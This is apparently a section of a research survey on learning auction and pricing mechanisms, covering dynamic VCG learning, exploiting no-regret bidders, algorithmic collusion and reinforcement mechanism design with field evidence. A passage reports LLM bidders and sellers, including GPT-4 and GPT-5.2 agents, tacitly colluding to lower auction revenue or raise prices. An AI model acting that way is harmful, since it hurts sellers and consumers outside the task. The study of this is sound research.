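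The seller must also choose a family of functions to approximate the value of each situation. If no function in the family fits well, some error remains no matter how much data the seller has. The paper argues that guarantees matter especially in mechanism design, because a learned rule that is not truthful or individually rational could harm participants. Deep reinforcement learning, which other researchers use to search for auction rules in simulation, rarely offers such guarantees.

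### A market that never restarts

Both methods assume that the market returns to the same starting state after every round, as the workshop's machine does when it is serviced. A real market usually continues from the state the last allocation left it in. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) studies a single endless sequence of auctions and compares the seller's results with the dynamic VCG mechanism's long-run average.

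Learning is harder when an allocation changes the later market. After the seller changes its policy, the market takes time to settle into a new pattern, and results from before then are a poor guide to how the policy will do in the long run. A participant who lies can also push the market into a bad state, and recovery may take many rounds.

The algorithm divides time into episodes and changes its policy and prices only between them. Each episode begins with a mixing phase, in which the seller runs the new policy but charges nothing while the market settles. The seller then charges the estimated VCG prices for the rest of the episode. Mixing phases grow with the logarithm of the episode's number k, while the charged phases grow roughly with √k, so the share of rounds without charges shrinks. The seller also considers only policies under which every combination of state and allocation makes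 up at least a small share δ of all rounds, so it keeps collecting the data it needs to evaluate policies it would never run.

To make this work, Leon and Etesami assume that whatever the seller does, the market moves from any state to any other in one step with probability at least α. Few markets fit this assumption. A shop with 100 items in stock can't sell out after a single sale, and in the workshop, B's job never wears the machine. The regret bound also grows as α falls, and α can't exceed 1 divided by the number of states, because the probabilities of the next states add up to 1. With a thousand states, α is at most 0.001.

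Learning even a small market can take a long time. Suppose there are ten states and five possible allocations, α is 0.05, δ is 0.01, and the seller sets the algorithm's allowance for failure to 1%. By Leon and Etesami's formulas, the hundredth episode would have about nine free rounds and 260,000 charged ones, and the market would already have run for about 17 million rounds.

The constant exploration also adds to regret in welfare, which grows as εT + T^(2/3). Here ε is the average amount per round that the seller gives up by never settling on a single allocation in each state. If ε is fixed, the average loss never disappears. Leon and Etesami state that a seller who knows T in advance can reduce regret to T^(2/3) by setting ε to about T^(−1/3). But the second term of their bound also contains the factor δ^(−1/3), and δ usually has to shrink along with ε. If the two shrink in proportion,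 that choice of ε makes the second term grow as T^(7/9). The best choice, an ε of about T^(−1/4), gives regret of T^(3/4). Their bound therefore doesn't establish the T^(2/3) rate in general.

An honest bidder's average gain can't stay below zero in the long run, whatever the other bidders do. The guarantee against lying is weaker because it requires the other bidders' reports to depend only on the current state and allocation. The proof doesn't cover the case where another bidder reacts to past prices, so that a lie today could change that bidder's later reports.

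### Earning revenue from bidders who shape the market

A seller that wants to maximise revenue faces a harder incentive problem than one that wants to maximise total welfare. Under dynamic VCG, each participant gains what she adds to total welfare, so Leon and Etesami can allow bidders who care about the distant future as much as the present. A revenue-maximising seller uses what it knows about bidders to charge them more, and Amin and colleagues showed that fully patient buyers can prevent it from benefiting from that knowledge.

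*A Reinforcement Learning Approach in Multi-Phase Second-Price Auction Design* (Ai, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that bidders discount the future. Each of its T rounds is a session of H second-price auctions. The seller chooses which item to offer next and sets a separate reserve price for each bidder. The order of the items matters because it changes what bidders will pay later. For example, an auction house may sell a few related antiques to raise expectations before it offers its most valuable piece.

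Golrezaei and colleagues, whose sellers also face impatient bidders, use increasingly long periods between updates of the reserve rule. In a changing market, a seller that waited twice as long each time might not update promptly when its data improve, because it can't predict when the market will reach unfamiliar states. Ai and colleagues' algorithm instead updates when the data on some aspect of the market have roughly doubled. This can happen soon after the last update, which would let a bidder who lied benefit quickly. The seller therefore keeps its old rule for a buffer period of another 3 · log T / log(1/γ) rounds, where γ is the bidders' discount factor per round.

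The other deterrent is a random offer. In each auction, with probability 1/(HT), the seller offers a random item to a random bidder at a random price between 0 and 3, the range of possible values. Like the commitment mechanisms described earlier, this penalizes false bids.

Suppose there are two bidders, 10,000 rounds of two auctions each, and a discount factor of 0.9. The seller makes about one random offer in the whole run, so a bidder whose bid is off by 0.3 expects to lose less than one millionth per auction. But a buffer period lasts about 262 rounds, after which she values any gain at a trillionth of the same gain today. Even if she then got every item for free forever, lying before the buffer would gain her less than the expected loss. Only lies smaller than about 0.004 could still benefit her.

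Small lies do little damage because the seller estimates bidders' average values from who wins, as in Golrezaei and colleagues' method. To learn how values vary around these averages, the seller would normally have to run rounds with random reserve prices, which lose revenue. Ai and colleagues avoid most of this loss by simulating those rounds. After each auction, the seller draws an imaginary reserve price and checks whether the actual bid would have met it.

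Revenue regret against the best policy for a known market grows as H³ · T^(1/2), up to logarithmic factors, or as H^(5/2) · T^(1/2) if the seller knows how values vary. This rate is faster partly because the seller can calculate every payment from the reserves and the bids in that auction, without estimating VCG prices for a market without each bidder. Ai and colleagues also assume that values vary smoothly, which rules out examples like Kleinberg's hidden interval, where the seller learns nothing about the best price from trying most others.

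The method depends heavily on the bidders being impatient. In the example, a discount factor of 0.99 would lengthen each buffer period to about 2,750 rounds, and one of 0.999 would lengthen it to about 27,600, which is more than the whole run. The seller must also know an upper bound below 1 on the bidders' discount factor.

### What the proofs assume about markets

All four learning methods assume the market changes by a fixed law that responds only to the seller's actions. This assumption suits a machine that wears out but not a supplier who decides whether to stay. A platform could estimate from its records how often suppliers leave when they get few orders. But if suppliers learn that the platform gives more orders to those who seem likely to leave, they may start threatening to leave, which would make the estimates wrong. Parkes and Singh let participants choose when to announce themselves,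 but they assume the café already knows the distribution of arrivals and values.

The seller must also observe the full state, and there may be too many states to learn about each one separately. A shop with 20 products, each either in stock or sold out, has about a million possible states. Lyu and colleagues' online method and Ai and colleagues' auction avoid this problem by assuming that values and transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known features. For the shop, these might include the number of products in stock and the season. The seller then only has to learn the weights, but the guarantees hold only if the features capture everything that affects values and transitions. *Pessimism meets VCG* allows more flexible functions, and its bounds include the error from a poor fit. Leon and Etesami don't summarize states with features, so their seller has to visit every combination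 of state and allocation in every episode.

There appears to be no published test of these methods on market data. Ai and colleagues tested theirs in simulations with 10,000 rounds, a discount factor of 0.9 and 30 trials per setting. In one trial with two auctions per round, their algorithm earned more than 98% of the revenue of a seller who knew the market. Over all 30 trials, its average regret was 203, against 756 for an earlier algorithm that ignores how one auction affects the next, and it did better in every trial. With one auction per round, where there is no later auction to affect, the two algorithms had similar average regrets, 107 and 100.

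## What happens when the bidders are learning algorithms too?

A proof that an auction is truthful shows which bid is best, but the bidder still has to find that bid. Nedelec and colleagues note that many bidders on online platforms use software that learns from past results instead of working out the best bid from the rules. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence from Microsoft's search engine Bing that most advertisers' bids are consistent with no-regret learning, in which a bidder's average loss compared with the best fixed bid shrinks towards zero.

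Any no-regret algorithm learns to bid well if the rules never change. For example, if it faces the same price in every round, it learns to buy only when its value is above the price. But a seller who is still learning changes the rules, and a seller who knows how the algorithm learns can change them to exploit it.

### Luring a buyer with free items

In the model of Braverman and colleagues, a seller offers one item per round to a single buyer, whose value for the item varies randomly between rounds. The buyer runs a separate copy of a learning algorithm for each possible value. Their main result applies if the algorithm is mean-based, which means it rarely picks an option whose total reward so far is far below another's. Formally, if an option's total is more than γT below another's, the algorithm picks it with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as the number of rounds T grows.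 Common versions of Exp3 and Hedge are mean-based.

Suppose there are 1,200 rounds, and the buyer's value is 1/4 in half of them, 1/2 in a quarter and 1 in the other quarter. The buyer can bid 0 and get nothing, or bid 1 and get the item. The seller charges nothing for the item in the first 600 rounds and 1 in the last 600.

| Buyer's value | Share of rounds | When it bids 1 | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
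| 1/4 | half | rounds 1 to 800 | 100 |
| 1/2 | a quarter | every round | 150 |
| 1 | a quarter | every round | 150 |

Each copy of the algorithm keeps a running total of what bidding 1 would have gained, given that copy's value. For a value of 1/4, this total reaches 150 during the free rounds, then falls by 3/4 per round. Bidding 1 therefore looks better than bidding 0 for another 200 rounds, although every purchase now loses money. For a value of 1/2, the total doesn't return to zero until the last round.

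The seller earns 400, while the best fixed price would earn 300. The buyer still has no regret, because at each value no fixed bid would have done better over the whole run. A fully rational buyer would have taken the free items and stopped when the price rose.

With more possible bids, the seller can time the free and expensive periods so that the buyer buys in every round but gains almost nothing overall. Braverman and colleagues prove that, over enough rounds, the seller can collect any share of the buyer's total value below 100%, which in this example means close to 600. She doesn't need to know how likely each value is. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends this result to several buyers.

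This auction works only if the buyer is willing to bid above its value. The seller can still exploit a buyer that never overbids by running a first-price auction with a falling reserve. In the example, a reserve of 1/2 for 400 rounds and 1/4 afterwards earns the seller 350. When its value is 1, the buyer keeps bidding 1/2 to the end, because that bid built up a lead in total payoff while 1/4 was too low to win.

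### Which learning algorithms resist

The buyer with a value of 1/2 would have done better to stop buying after round 800, as it did when its value was 1/4. Braverman and colleagues designed an algorithm that also has low regret relative to acting as if the buyer's value were lower. Against a buyer using this algorithm, the seller can do no better in the long run than charge the best fixed price.

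Later papers call this property strategic robustness. In the definition of Cai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?*, a bidding algorithm is g(T)-strategically robust if the seller's revenue over T rounds is at most

T · M + g(T),

where M is the revenue of the best single-round mechanism. Bidding zero in every round satisfies this easily but can have high regret, so the aim is for both regret and g(T) to grow more slowly than T.

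Two papers from 2026 independently showed that standard algorithms can do this if the buyer gives them a different task. The buyer runs a single copy of the algorithm instead of one per value. That copy chooses how often to use each bid, and the buyer matches higher bids to higher values. The algorithm's reward for each bid is how much the buyer's expected gain would change if the buyer used that bid slightly more often. Kumar, Schneider and Sivan introduced this approach in 2024 for one algorithm, online gradient ascent.

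An example shows why this limits the seller. Suppose all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the reserve is 0.5, and past free items have led the buyer to bid 0.5 whenever its value exceeds 0.3. The seller earns 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 per round on average, more than the 0.25 she could earn from a rational buyer. A fixed price of 0.3 would sell equally often to a rational buyer and earn 0.21. The difference between 0.35 and 0.21 equals the buyer's loss on its least valuable purchase (0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2) times the 70% of rounds in which it buys.

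Bidding 0.5 slightly more often would mean buying at values just below 0.3, so the algorithm records a reward of −0.2 for that bid. By this measure, the buyer earns 0.14 less per round than if it always bid zero. Under a no-regret algorithm, that shortfall can't grow in proportion to T, so the seller's extra revenue can't either. Cai and colleagues also show that low regret in the ordinary sense isn't enough. In their counterexample, the buyer does better than any fixed strategy, but the seller still earns more than M per round by an amount that doesn't shrink.

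With K possible bids, regret and extra revenue are both of order √(T log K) under multiplicative weights (another name for Hedge) and √(TK) under gradient ascent. For a million rounds and 100 bids, these are about 2,100 and 10,000, ignoring constants. Another algorithm in the same paper limits the extra revenue to a constant, with regret of order √(T(log K + log T)). If the buyer has to learn how likely its own values are, regret and extra revenue both rise by about √(T log(T/δ)), and the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ.

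Cai and colleagues cover a single buyer in first-price auctions. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) proves a similar result for n bidders, even if the seller changes the auction format every round. In each format, a higher bid must never lower the chance of winning, and a bid of zero must cost nothing. If all bidders use multiplicative weights in this way, the seller's extra revenue is at most of order n√(T log K). In both papers, bidders must learn enough after each auction to work out how their other bids would have done.

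### Q-learning in first-price auctions

When several programs bid against each other, the seller can lose revenue without anyone intending it. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) simulates two bidders who each value every item at 1 and can bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. If they understood the game, both would bid 0.95 in either a first-price or a second-price auction.

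The bidders use Q-learning, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each keeps an estimate Q(b) of the long-run value of every bid b, and after using a bid it updates that estimate to

0.95 · Q(b) + 0.05 · (gain + 0.99 · highest current estimate).

Each bidder normally uses the bid with the highest estimate. It also tries random bids, at a rate that starts at 2.5% and halves about every 3,500 auctions. All the estimates start far too high, so the bidders try many bids early on before they settle. The estimates are their only memory of earlier auctions, so they cannot follow a rule such as "punish a rival who outbids me".

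Over 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each, average revenue per auction was 0.95 in the second-price format and 0.24 in the first-price format. Banchio and Skrzypacz explain the low first-price bids as follows. If both bidders bid 0.30, each wins half the time and gains 0.35 on average. If one of them then tries 0.35, it wins every auction and gains 0.65. The other keeps losing and searches until it also bids 0.35, and both then gain only 0.325 on average. The first bidder's estimate for 0.30 dates from when that bid earned more, so the bidder drifts back to 0.30, and the other may follow.

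In a second-price auction, a winning bidder gains nothing by lowering its bid to just above its rival's, so bids tend to move only upwards. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added an artificial push towards low bids, second-price bids also fell below the competitive level.

Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won removed most of the problem, because they could then update all their estimates after each auction. When a rival bids 0.35, the estimated payoff from bidding 0.30 falls, so bidders no longer return to 0.30 because of an old estimate. In 500 simulations with this feedback, first-price bids came close to the competitive level. Google started giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its display-ad auctions to the first-price format.

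### Collusion or unfinished exploration?

Low bids that look like collusion may occur just because the algorithms stopped exploring too soon. In the main experiments, the exploration schedule gives each bidder only about 125 random bids in a million auctions. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the low bids depend on the starting estimates, and that bids rise when a Q-learner faces a rival using Exp3. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) found that the auction format made almost no difference to revenue with Q-learning, that second-price auctions earned more with two bandit algorithms, and that first-price auctions earned more when bidders spread a fixed budget over time.

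Q-learning sellers can get stuck at high prices in the same way, and research on them points to similar causes. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) describes sellers who happen to reach the same high price just as exploration dies out and then almost never update their estimates for other prices. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) found that it is hard for all sellers to earn high profits when their algorithms have different settings. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that high prices can last without communication or punishment, and it proves a lower bound on how often this happens that is higher when the sellers explore less.

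Banchio and Skrzypacz anticipated this objection and ran a simulation of 100 million auctions in which exploration never stopped. First-price bids moved up and down but stayed low most of the time. This was a single run, but it suggests that exploring for longer isn't enough to prevent low bids if each bidder updates only its estimate of the value of the bid it has just made. The bidders aren't enforcing an agreement, since they can't remember who broke one. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) attributes such outcomes to statistical errors.

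The remedy depends on the cause. More feedback corrects outdated estimates, but Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that it could also show bidders with a memory what their rivals did and so help them collude.

### Training a platform's rules against high prices

The learning algorithms in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) are sellers with a memory of the last round's prices. Calvano and colleagues had already shown that such sellers can learn to collude. A shopping platform can respond by choosing which sellers to show customers. Brero and colleagues use reinforcement learning to find a price threshold above which the platform hides a seller.

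The platform can judge a rule only after the sellers have adapted to it. Each training episode therefore has two phases:

1. For 50,000 steps, the sellers learn to set prices under the platform's current rule, and the platform receives no reward.
2. For 30 steps, the sellers stop learning, and the platform's reward is the consumer surplus, which measures how much customers gain from their purchases.

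With two sellers whose costs were 1, the learned rules led both to charge about 1.24, the lowest price on the grid that covered their costs. Consumer surplus was close to its maximum of about 0.94 and higher than under rules that earlier researchers had designed by hand. When the platform instead received a reward at every step while the sellers were still adapting, it did no better than the best of those hand-designed rules.

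A fixed threshold can fail when costs change. If costs rise to 1.38, no seller can profit at 1.24, and the platform ends up showing no sellers. A threshold that depends on current prices worked much better, provided that training included random prices in 40% of the reward steps.

Brero and colleagues got similar results when the platform couldn't see the sellers' internal estimates, a setting they call learning "in the wild". But training took 50 million steps, which would be about 95 years if real sellers changed their prices once a minute.

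Follow-up work looks at the sellers' algorithms instead. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) points out that platform rules require a central platform that can impose them. Its method, CURB, adds a penalty to each agent's learning rule so that collusion based on threats cannot last. But firms would have to adopt CURB, and they profit from collusion. A regulator could require suitable algorithms, an approach that *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) discusses for no-regret methods. In auctions, the regulator would also need to require strategic robustness, or bidders could be open to the manipulation that Braverman and colleagues describe.

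### Language models as bidders

Language models can bid without a long training period, but their behaviour depends on the wording of their instructions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 bidders compete in 24 runs of 300 first-price auctions. Both bidders had the same value for the item, saw the results of the last 100 auctions and wrote plans to consult in later ones. All the prompts included the instruction to maximise long-run profit.

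When the prompt added that lower bids mean lower payments, the average profit per bidder was 0.115v, so the auctioneer's revenue was about 77% of the item's value. When it instead added that higher bids win more often, the average profit was 0.006v and revenue was about 99% of the value. With the first prompt, bidders often bid well below their value even though they learned the lowest bid that would have won, the information that made Q-learners competitive.

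More capable models may not solve this problem. In a related pricing experiment in February 2026, GPT-5.2 sellers charged 1.79 on average, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

In single auctions, however, more capable models make far fewer mistakes. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in groups of three bidders. In second-price auctions, GPT-4o's bids were off by 8.7% of the average value, compared with 5.6% for people in earlier experiments and 0.2% for GPT-5-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering. GPT-4o mostly bid too little, while people mostly bid too much. Showing models the results of earlier auctions made no meaningful difference.

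How an auction collects bids also matters. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) compared a sealed-bid second-price auction with an ascending clock auction, in which the price rises and each bidder repeatedly decides whether to stay in. Both use the same rule for who wins and what the winner pays. The table shows the average difference between bid and value, in dollars, for values between 0 and 49.

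| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

A prompt that laid out the possible outcomes roughly halved the errors in sealed bids, while prompts to think about opponents' beliefs made play worse overall. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose older models that still make mistakes, and found that such prompts do little for models that already bid almost truthfully.

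### When the designer and the bidders explore together

Testing a new rule also disrupts what the bidders have learned. If they need 50,000 auctions to adapt, the number sellers had in Brero and colleagues' simulations, a designer with a million auctions can test only 20 rules for long enough. With shorter tests, she measures how bidders behave while they are still learning.

The order in which the seller tests prices can also mislead her. In the 1,200-round example, the buyer accepts a price of 1 in all 200 rounds after the free period. A seller who stopped there would conclude that this price earns 1 per round, when in the long run it earns only 0.25. Sellers who start with a low reserve and then raise it, as some of the pricing methods described earlier do, risk a milder form of this error if their bidders are mean-based. The free rounds in Devanur and Kakade's auction don't have this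 effect, because bids don't influence who gets them and so no bid builds up a lead in total payoff.

Bidders' exploration can also distort the designer's data. The designer learns nothing about an item's value to a bidder from a random bid, and a reserve price based on the low bids Q-learners make in first-price auctions would be far below what they could pay. Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won reduces their need to experiment with random bids. If they adapt faster as a result, the designer can also test more rules.

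## Can reinforcement learning find better auction rules in simulation?

A simulator lets a designer test as many rules as her computing power allows. The shopping platform in the previous section needed 50 million steps to learn its price threshold, which could take decades in a live market. In a simulation, a rule that drives every bidder away wastes only computing time. Rawat notes that reinforcement-learning researchers can generate millions of simulated runs at almost no extra cost, but their successes depend on accurate simulators.

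What the designer has to simulate depends on the rule. If a rule is truthful by construction, she knows that participants will report their preferences honestly, so she only has to simulate those preferences. Otherwise she must also predict how participants will respond to each rule, or measure how much they could gain by lying.

### Learning within a truthful family

A sequential price mechanism offers each participant in turn a price for every item still available. As with posted prices for other one-time buyers, honesty is a dominant strategy, so she takes the items that give her the largest gain at those prices. The designer still has to choose the order of participants and the prices, and *Reinforcement Learning of Sequential Price Mechanisms* (Brero, Eden and colleagues, 2020) uses reinforcement learning to find them.

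The choice of prices matters even in a small example. Suppose a mechanism offers one item to two buyers in turn, and each is equally likely to value it at 1 or 3. If the item is free, the first buyer takes it, and the average value created is 2. If both buyers are charged 2, nobody takes the item when both values are 1, and the average is 2.25. The best mechanism charges the first buyer 2 and, if that buyer refuses, offers the item free to the second. The item then always goes to a buyer with the highest value, and the average is 2.5.

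With three such buyers and two identical items, prices should also depend on earlier purchases. The mechanism should charge the first buyer 2. If she refuses, there are enough items for the remaining buyers, so both items should be free. If she buys, two buyers remain for one item, so the mechanism should charge the second buyer 2 and, if she refuses, offer the item free to the last buyer. This gives an average value of 4.75, while prices fixed in advance can achieve at most 4.5, even if each buyer has her own price. When values are correlated, the best order of buyers can also depend on earlier purchases, because one buyer's decision may reveal what the others are likely to pay.

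Brero and colleagues treat the design problem as a Markov decision process in which part of the state, the participants' values, is hidden from the mechanism. Each action selects the next participant and sets her prices, and the only observation that follows is what she takes. The reward comes at the end and can be total value, revenue or the value received by the worst-off participant. The simulator draws values from a known distribution and has each participant choose her best option. The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts a small neural network in limited steps to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely.

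In one set of experiments, 20 participants with correlated values wanted one of five identical items. The learned mechanism created clearly more value than the best fixed prices or giving the items away to participants in random order. When there were few items, or almost enough for everyone, all the approaches came close to the optimum. In theory, the network needs as input only who has taken what and who is still waiting, but it learned faster when the input also included past prices. It found the optimal mechanism in all five of the smaller markets designed to test the theory. Brero and colleagues trained each network six times and plotted the three best runs, so a single run might do worse.

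An error in the simulated values makes the mechanism less efficient but doesn't give anyone a reason to lie. Suppose the two buyers in the first example actually value the item at 1 or 1.9. The first buyer always refuses a price of 2, so the second always gets the item and values it at 1.45 on average, below the possible 1.675.

### Learning a rule whose incentives are only measured

Sequential price mechanisms don't include auctions in which everyone bids at once. When several different items are for sale, nobody knows in general which truthful auction earns the most revenue, even with two bidders and two items. Dütting and colleagues introduced RegretNet in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017) to search for such an auction. It uses two neural networks, one for the allocation and one for the payments.

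RegretNet doesn't use reinforcement learning and has nothing to explore. As *ProportionNet* (2020) explains, the designer is assumed to know the distribution of values, so she can draw as many sets of bids as she likes and calculate how a small change to the networks would affect revenue. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw values for all bidders.
2. For each bidder, search for the most profitable lie by moving her bid in small steps in whichever direction increases her gain.
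3. Adjust the networks to raise revenue minus a penalty for the gains found in step 2.

Researchers in this area call a bidder's gain from her best lie "regret", but it is unrelated to a bandit learner's regret. RegretNet never charges a bidder more than the reported value of what she gets, so honest bidders don't lose money. Where the optimal auction is known, RegretNet's revenue came very close to the optimal revenue and sometimes slightly exceeded it. No exactly truthful auction can exceed the optimal revenue on average, so the excess must come from remaining incentives to lie or from sampling error.

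The measured gain from lying is accurate only if the search finds the bidder's best lie. If a bidder can report 1,000 different values for each of ten items, she has 10³⁰ possible reports, far too many to check. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested RegretNet and two later designs, ALGnet and RegretFormer, with three bidders and ten items. It measured the gain from lying in each auction using that design's own search settings and those of the other two. The table shows the gains in thousandths.

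| Search settings | RegretNet auction | ALGnet auction | RegretFormer auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet's | 1.62 | 4.78 | 10.59 |
| ALGnet's | 0.40 | 1.56 | 144.02 |
| RegretFormer's | 1.55 | 3.89 | 5.17 |

Each figure is a lower bound, because a bidder could gain at least that much by using the lie the search found, and a better lie may exist. RegretFormer's own search starts from a single random report and takes large steps. ALGnet's search starts from 300 reports, takes much smaller steps, and found a gain 28 times as large. But thorough searches are slow. With five bidders, a three-hour search of ALGnet found a gain of 0.15 thousandths, while a 217-hour search found 5.24. You et al. speed up the search by first finding the best lie about each item separately, then using those lies as starting points.

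*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) uses formal verification, which can check every possible lie instead of a sample. For one set of ten auctions, the check took between 21 and 100 minutes. The paper also trained its own version of RegretNet as a baseline, and the auctions it reports passed the check. But it suggests that RegretNet may need much more training with three or more bidders.

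### Learning against a model of the bidders

Many commercial platforms use rules that don't make honesty the best strategy, and their participants aren't fully rational. Tang (2017), in *Reinforcement Mechanism Design*, proposed modelling how participants actually behave and using reinforcement learning to optimise the rules against that model. Unlike the dynamic VCG methods described earlier, this approach has no proof that honesty is the best strategy. Tang applied it to the shopping site Taobao and the search engine Baidu, and reported that it outperformed the rules both companies were using.

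*Reinforcement Mechanism Design for e-commerce* (Cai, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2017) studies how a site like Taobao should divide impressions (opportunities to be shown to a buyer) among competing sellers. The platform sees each seller's recent price, impressions and sales, and its reward is the sellers' total revenue. Sellers set prices using one of four bandit algorithms, including UCB and Exp3, so the impressions they receive affect the prices they try next.

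Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a seller has a cost of 0.4. With a fixed number of impressions, the seller's profit is highest at a price of 0.7, where revenue is 0.21 per impression. A price of 0.5 would raise revenue to 0.25 but cut profit from 0.09 to 0.05, so the seller gains from the lower price only if the platform gives it more than 1.8 times as many impressions. A platform that considers only current revenue can't plan for how sellers will change their prices in response to the impressions they get.

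A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm failed to converge with 200 simulated sellers. It identified sellers by their position in the input, so it also performed poorly when sellers changed. Cai and colleagues instead used a separate small network for each seller, which took in that seller's record and a summary of the whole market. Their algorithm earned more revenue than the standard one and two simpler rules against all four types of seller and a mixture of them. It also did best with 10,000 simulated sellers, after the researchers divided the market into 50 groups.

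The Baidu application uses a model fitted to data from real bidders. Shen, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Mechanism Design*, selected 400 keywords that brought in about 10% of Baidu's revenue, each with at most three main bidders. They trained a neural network on eight months of data to predict each bidder's next-day bids from the previous four days' bids, impressions, clicks and payments. This didn't require assuming that bidders have a fixed value per click or choose the best strategy.

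In the resulting simulator, an action sets a separate reserve price for each bidder, and the reward is the day's revenue. Monte Carlo tree search searches five steps ahead, and at each step it can raise each reserve by 5%, lower it by 5% or leave it unchanged. With three bidders, there are up to 27 combinations per step and about 14 million five-step plans, so the search tries only some of them. Limiting each change to 5% avoids sudden disruptions for advertisers.

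Over 120 simulated days, tree search earned more than Baidu's existing reserve prices and every other rule that Shen and colleagues tried. But a much simpler rule did almost as well. It tests a 5% cut to one randomly chosen reserve price, and raises that price by 5% instead if the cut doesn't increase revenue. Shen and colleagues suggest that the bidders may not be very strategic. The researchers measured these gains with the same bidder model that the search used to plan, so an error in the model would affect both the search's plans and the measured gains.

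### Evidence from live markets

Shen and colleagues checked part of the simulation against an earlier experiment at Baidu. The company had set each reserve price to the level that would earn the most if bidders didn't change their bids. Revenue jumped at first but fell after 10 to 20 days as bidders adjusted, leaving a gain of about 10%. The simulator reproduced this pattern. A model with fixed bids would have predicted that the initial jump would last.

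Baidu later adopted what Shen and colleagues call a mild version of their system, and they report that it significantly increased revenue. A speaker biography on ShanghaiTech University's *AI-driven mechanism design* page puts the increase at over 5%, but a biography is much weaker evidence than a published experiment.

The Yahoo experiment mentioned in the first section was a controlled test of reserve prices calculated from auction theory, without reinforcement learning. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2009) describes how Yahoo simulated bidding on each of 461,648 keywords under different distributions of values. For each keyword, Yahoo picked the distribution that best matched the number of bidders and the average and spread of their bids, then used it to calculate the best reserve. The median was 20 cents per click, twice the 10-cent reserve Yahoo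 used for all keywords at the time.

Yahoo moved reserves only about halfway to the calculated price. In simulations of a typical keyword with six bidders and a calculated reserve of 37 cents, the old reserve earned 86% of the maximum revenue and the halfway reserve of 23.5 cents earned 96%. Going halfway captured most of the gain, and setting a reserve too high could cost much more than setting it too low.

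About 95% of the keywords, chosen at random, got new reserves, and the rest were the control group. After adjusting for changes in the number of searches, the 2009 paper estimated that the new reserves raised revenue by 2.7%. The gain was about 10% for keywords with few bidders and 2.5% for those with many. Theory predicts this difference, because a reserve matters less when bidders already push up the price. The journal version, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2023), also reports a substantial increase in revenue.

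However, the 2009 estimates also show a loss of 9% on keywords with a calculated reserve below 20 cents, which brought in about 7% of revenue. Ostrovsky and Schwarz suggest that simplifications in the model caused the loss. The calculation treated all ads as equally likely to get clicks, but Yahoo gave popular ads a discount on the reserve. If the reserve for a keyword rose only from 10 to 12 cents, some advertisers could end up with a lower reserve than before. The calculation also ignored the possibility that advertisers would bid less to keep future reserves down.

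### How a wrong bidder model can reverse a gain

Advertisers may also have goals that the model leaves out. *Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets* (Choi and Mela, 2018) reports field experiments with display ads in which advertisers raised their bids when the reserve went up. A model in which each advertiser bids her value would not predict this. Choi and Mela's explanation is that advertisers need a minimum number of impressions to reach enough people. The later article *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* builds this minimum into its model of bidders and reports that reserve prices raised the publisher's revenue by 35% compared with a reserve of zero.

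Suppose an advertiser with no rivals values impressions at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table shows average revenue per impression both when she buys only those worth the price and when she needs at least half of them.

| Reserve price | Buys only what is worth the price | Needs half of the impressions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

If the simulator assumes that a buyer needs half of the impressions, it predicts that raising the reserve price from 0.5 to 0.7 will increase revenue by 40%. If she has no such need, revenue falls by 16%. Data collected at a reserve of 0.5 can't reveal the mistake, because she buys the same impressions at that reserve whether or not she has the need.

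A model that fits past data well can still fail at prices nobody has tried. At a reserve of 0.8, a simulator might predict that the advertiser would still buy half the impressions, for revenue of 0.40. But those impressions are worth only 0.75 to her on average, so she would do better to leave, and revenue would be zero.

A search through many rules also tends to pick rules whose revenue the simulator overestimates. Suppose a designer compares 1,000 rules that are all exactly as good as the current one, and the simulator's revenue estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2%. The rule with the highest estimate will appear to be about 6.5% better than the current one, and testing more rules would make this false gain larger.

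Live tests can catch such errors before a full launch. *Dynamic Reserve Price Design for Lazada Sponsored Search* (Li, 2022) describes reserve prices used by the shopping platform Lazada. Lazada tested them on stored data and then in A/B tests, which compare randomly chosen groups under the old and new rules, before fully deploying them. The reserve prices also account for the harm unwanted ads do to users' experience.

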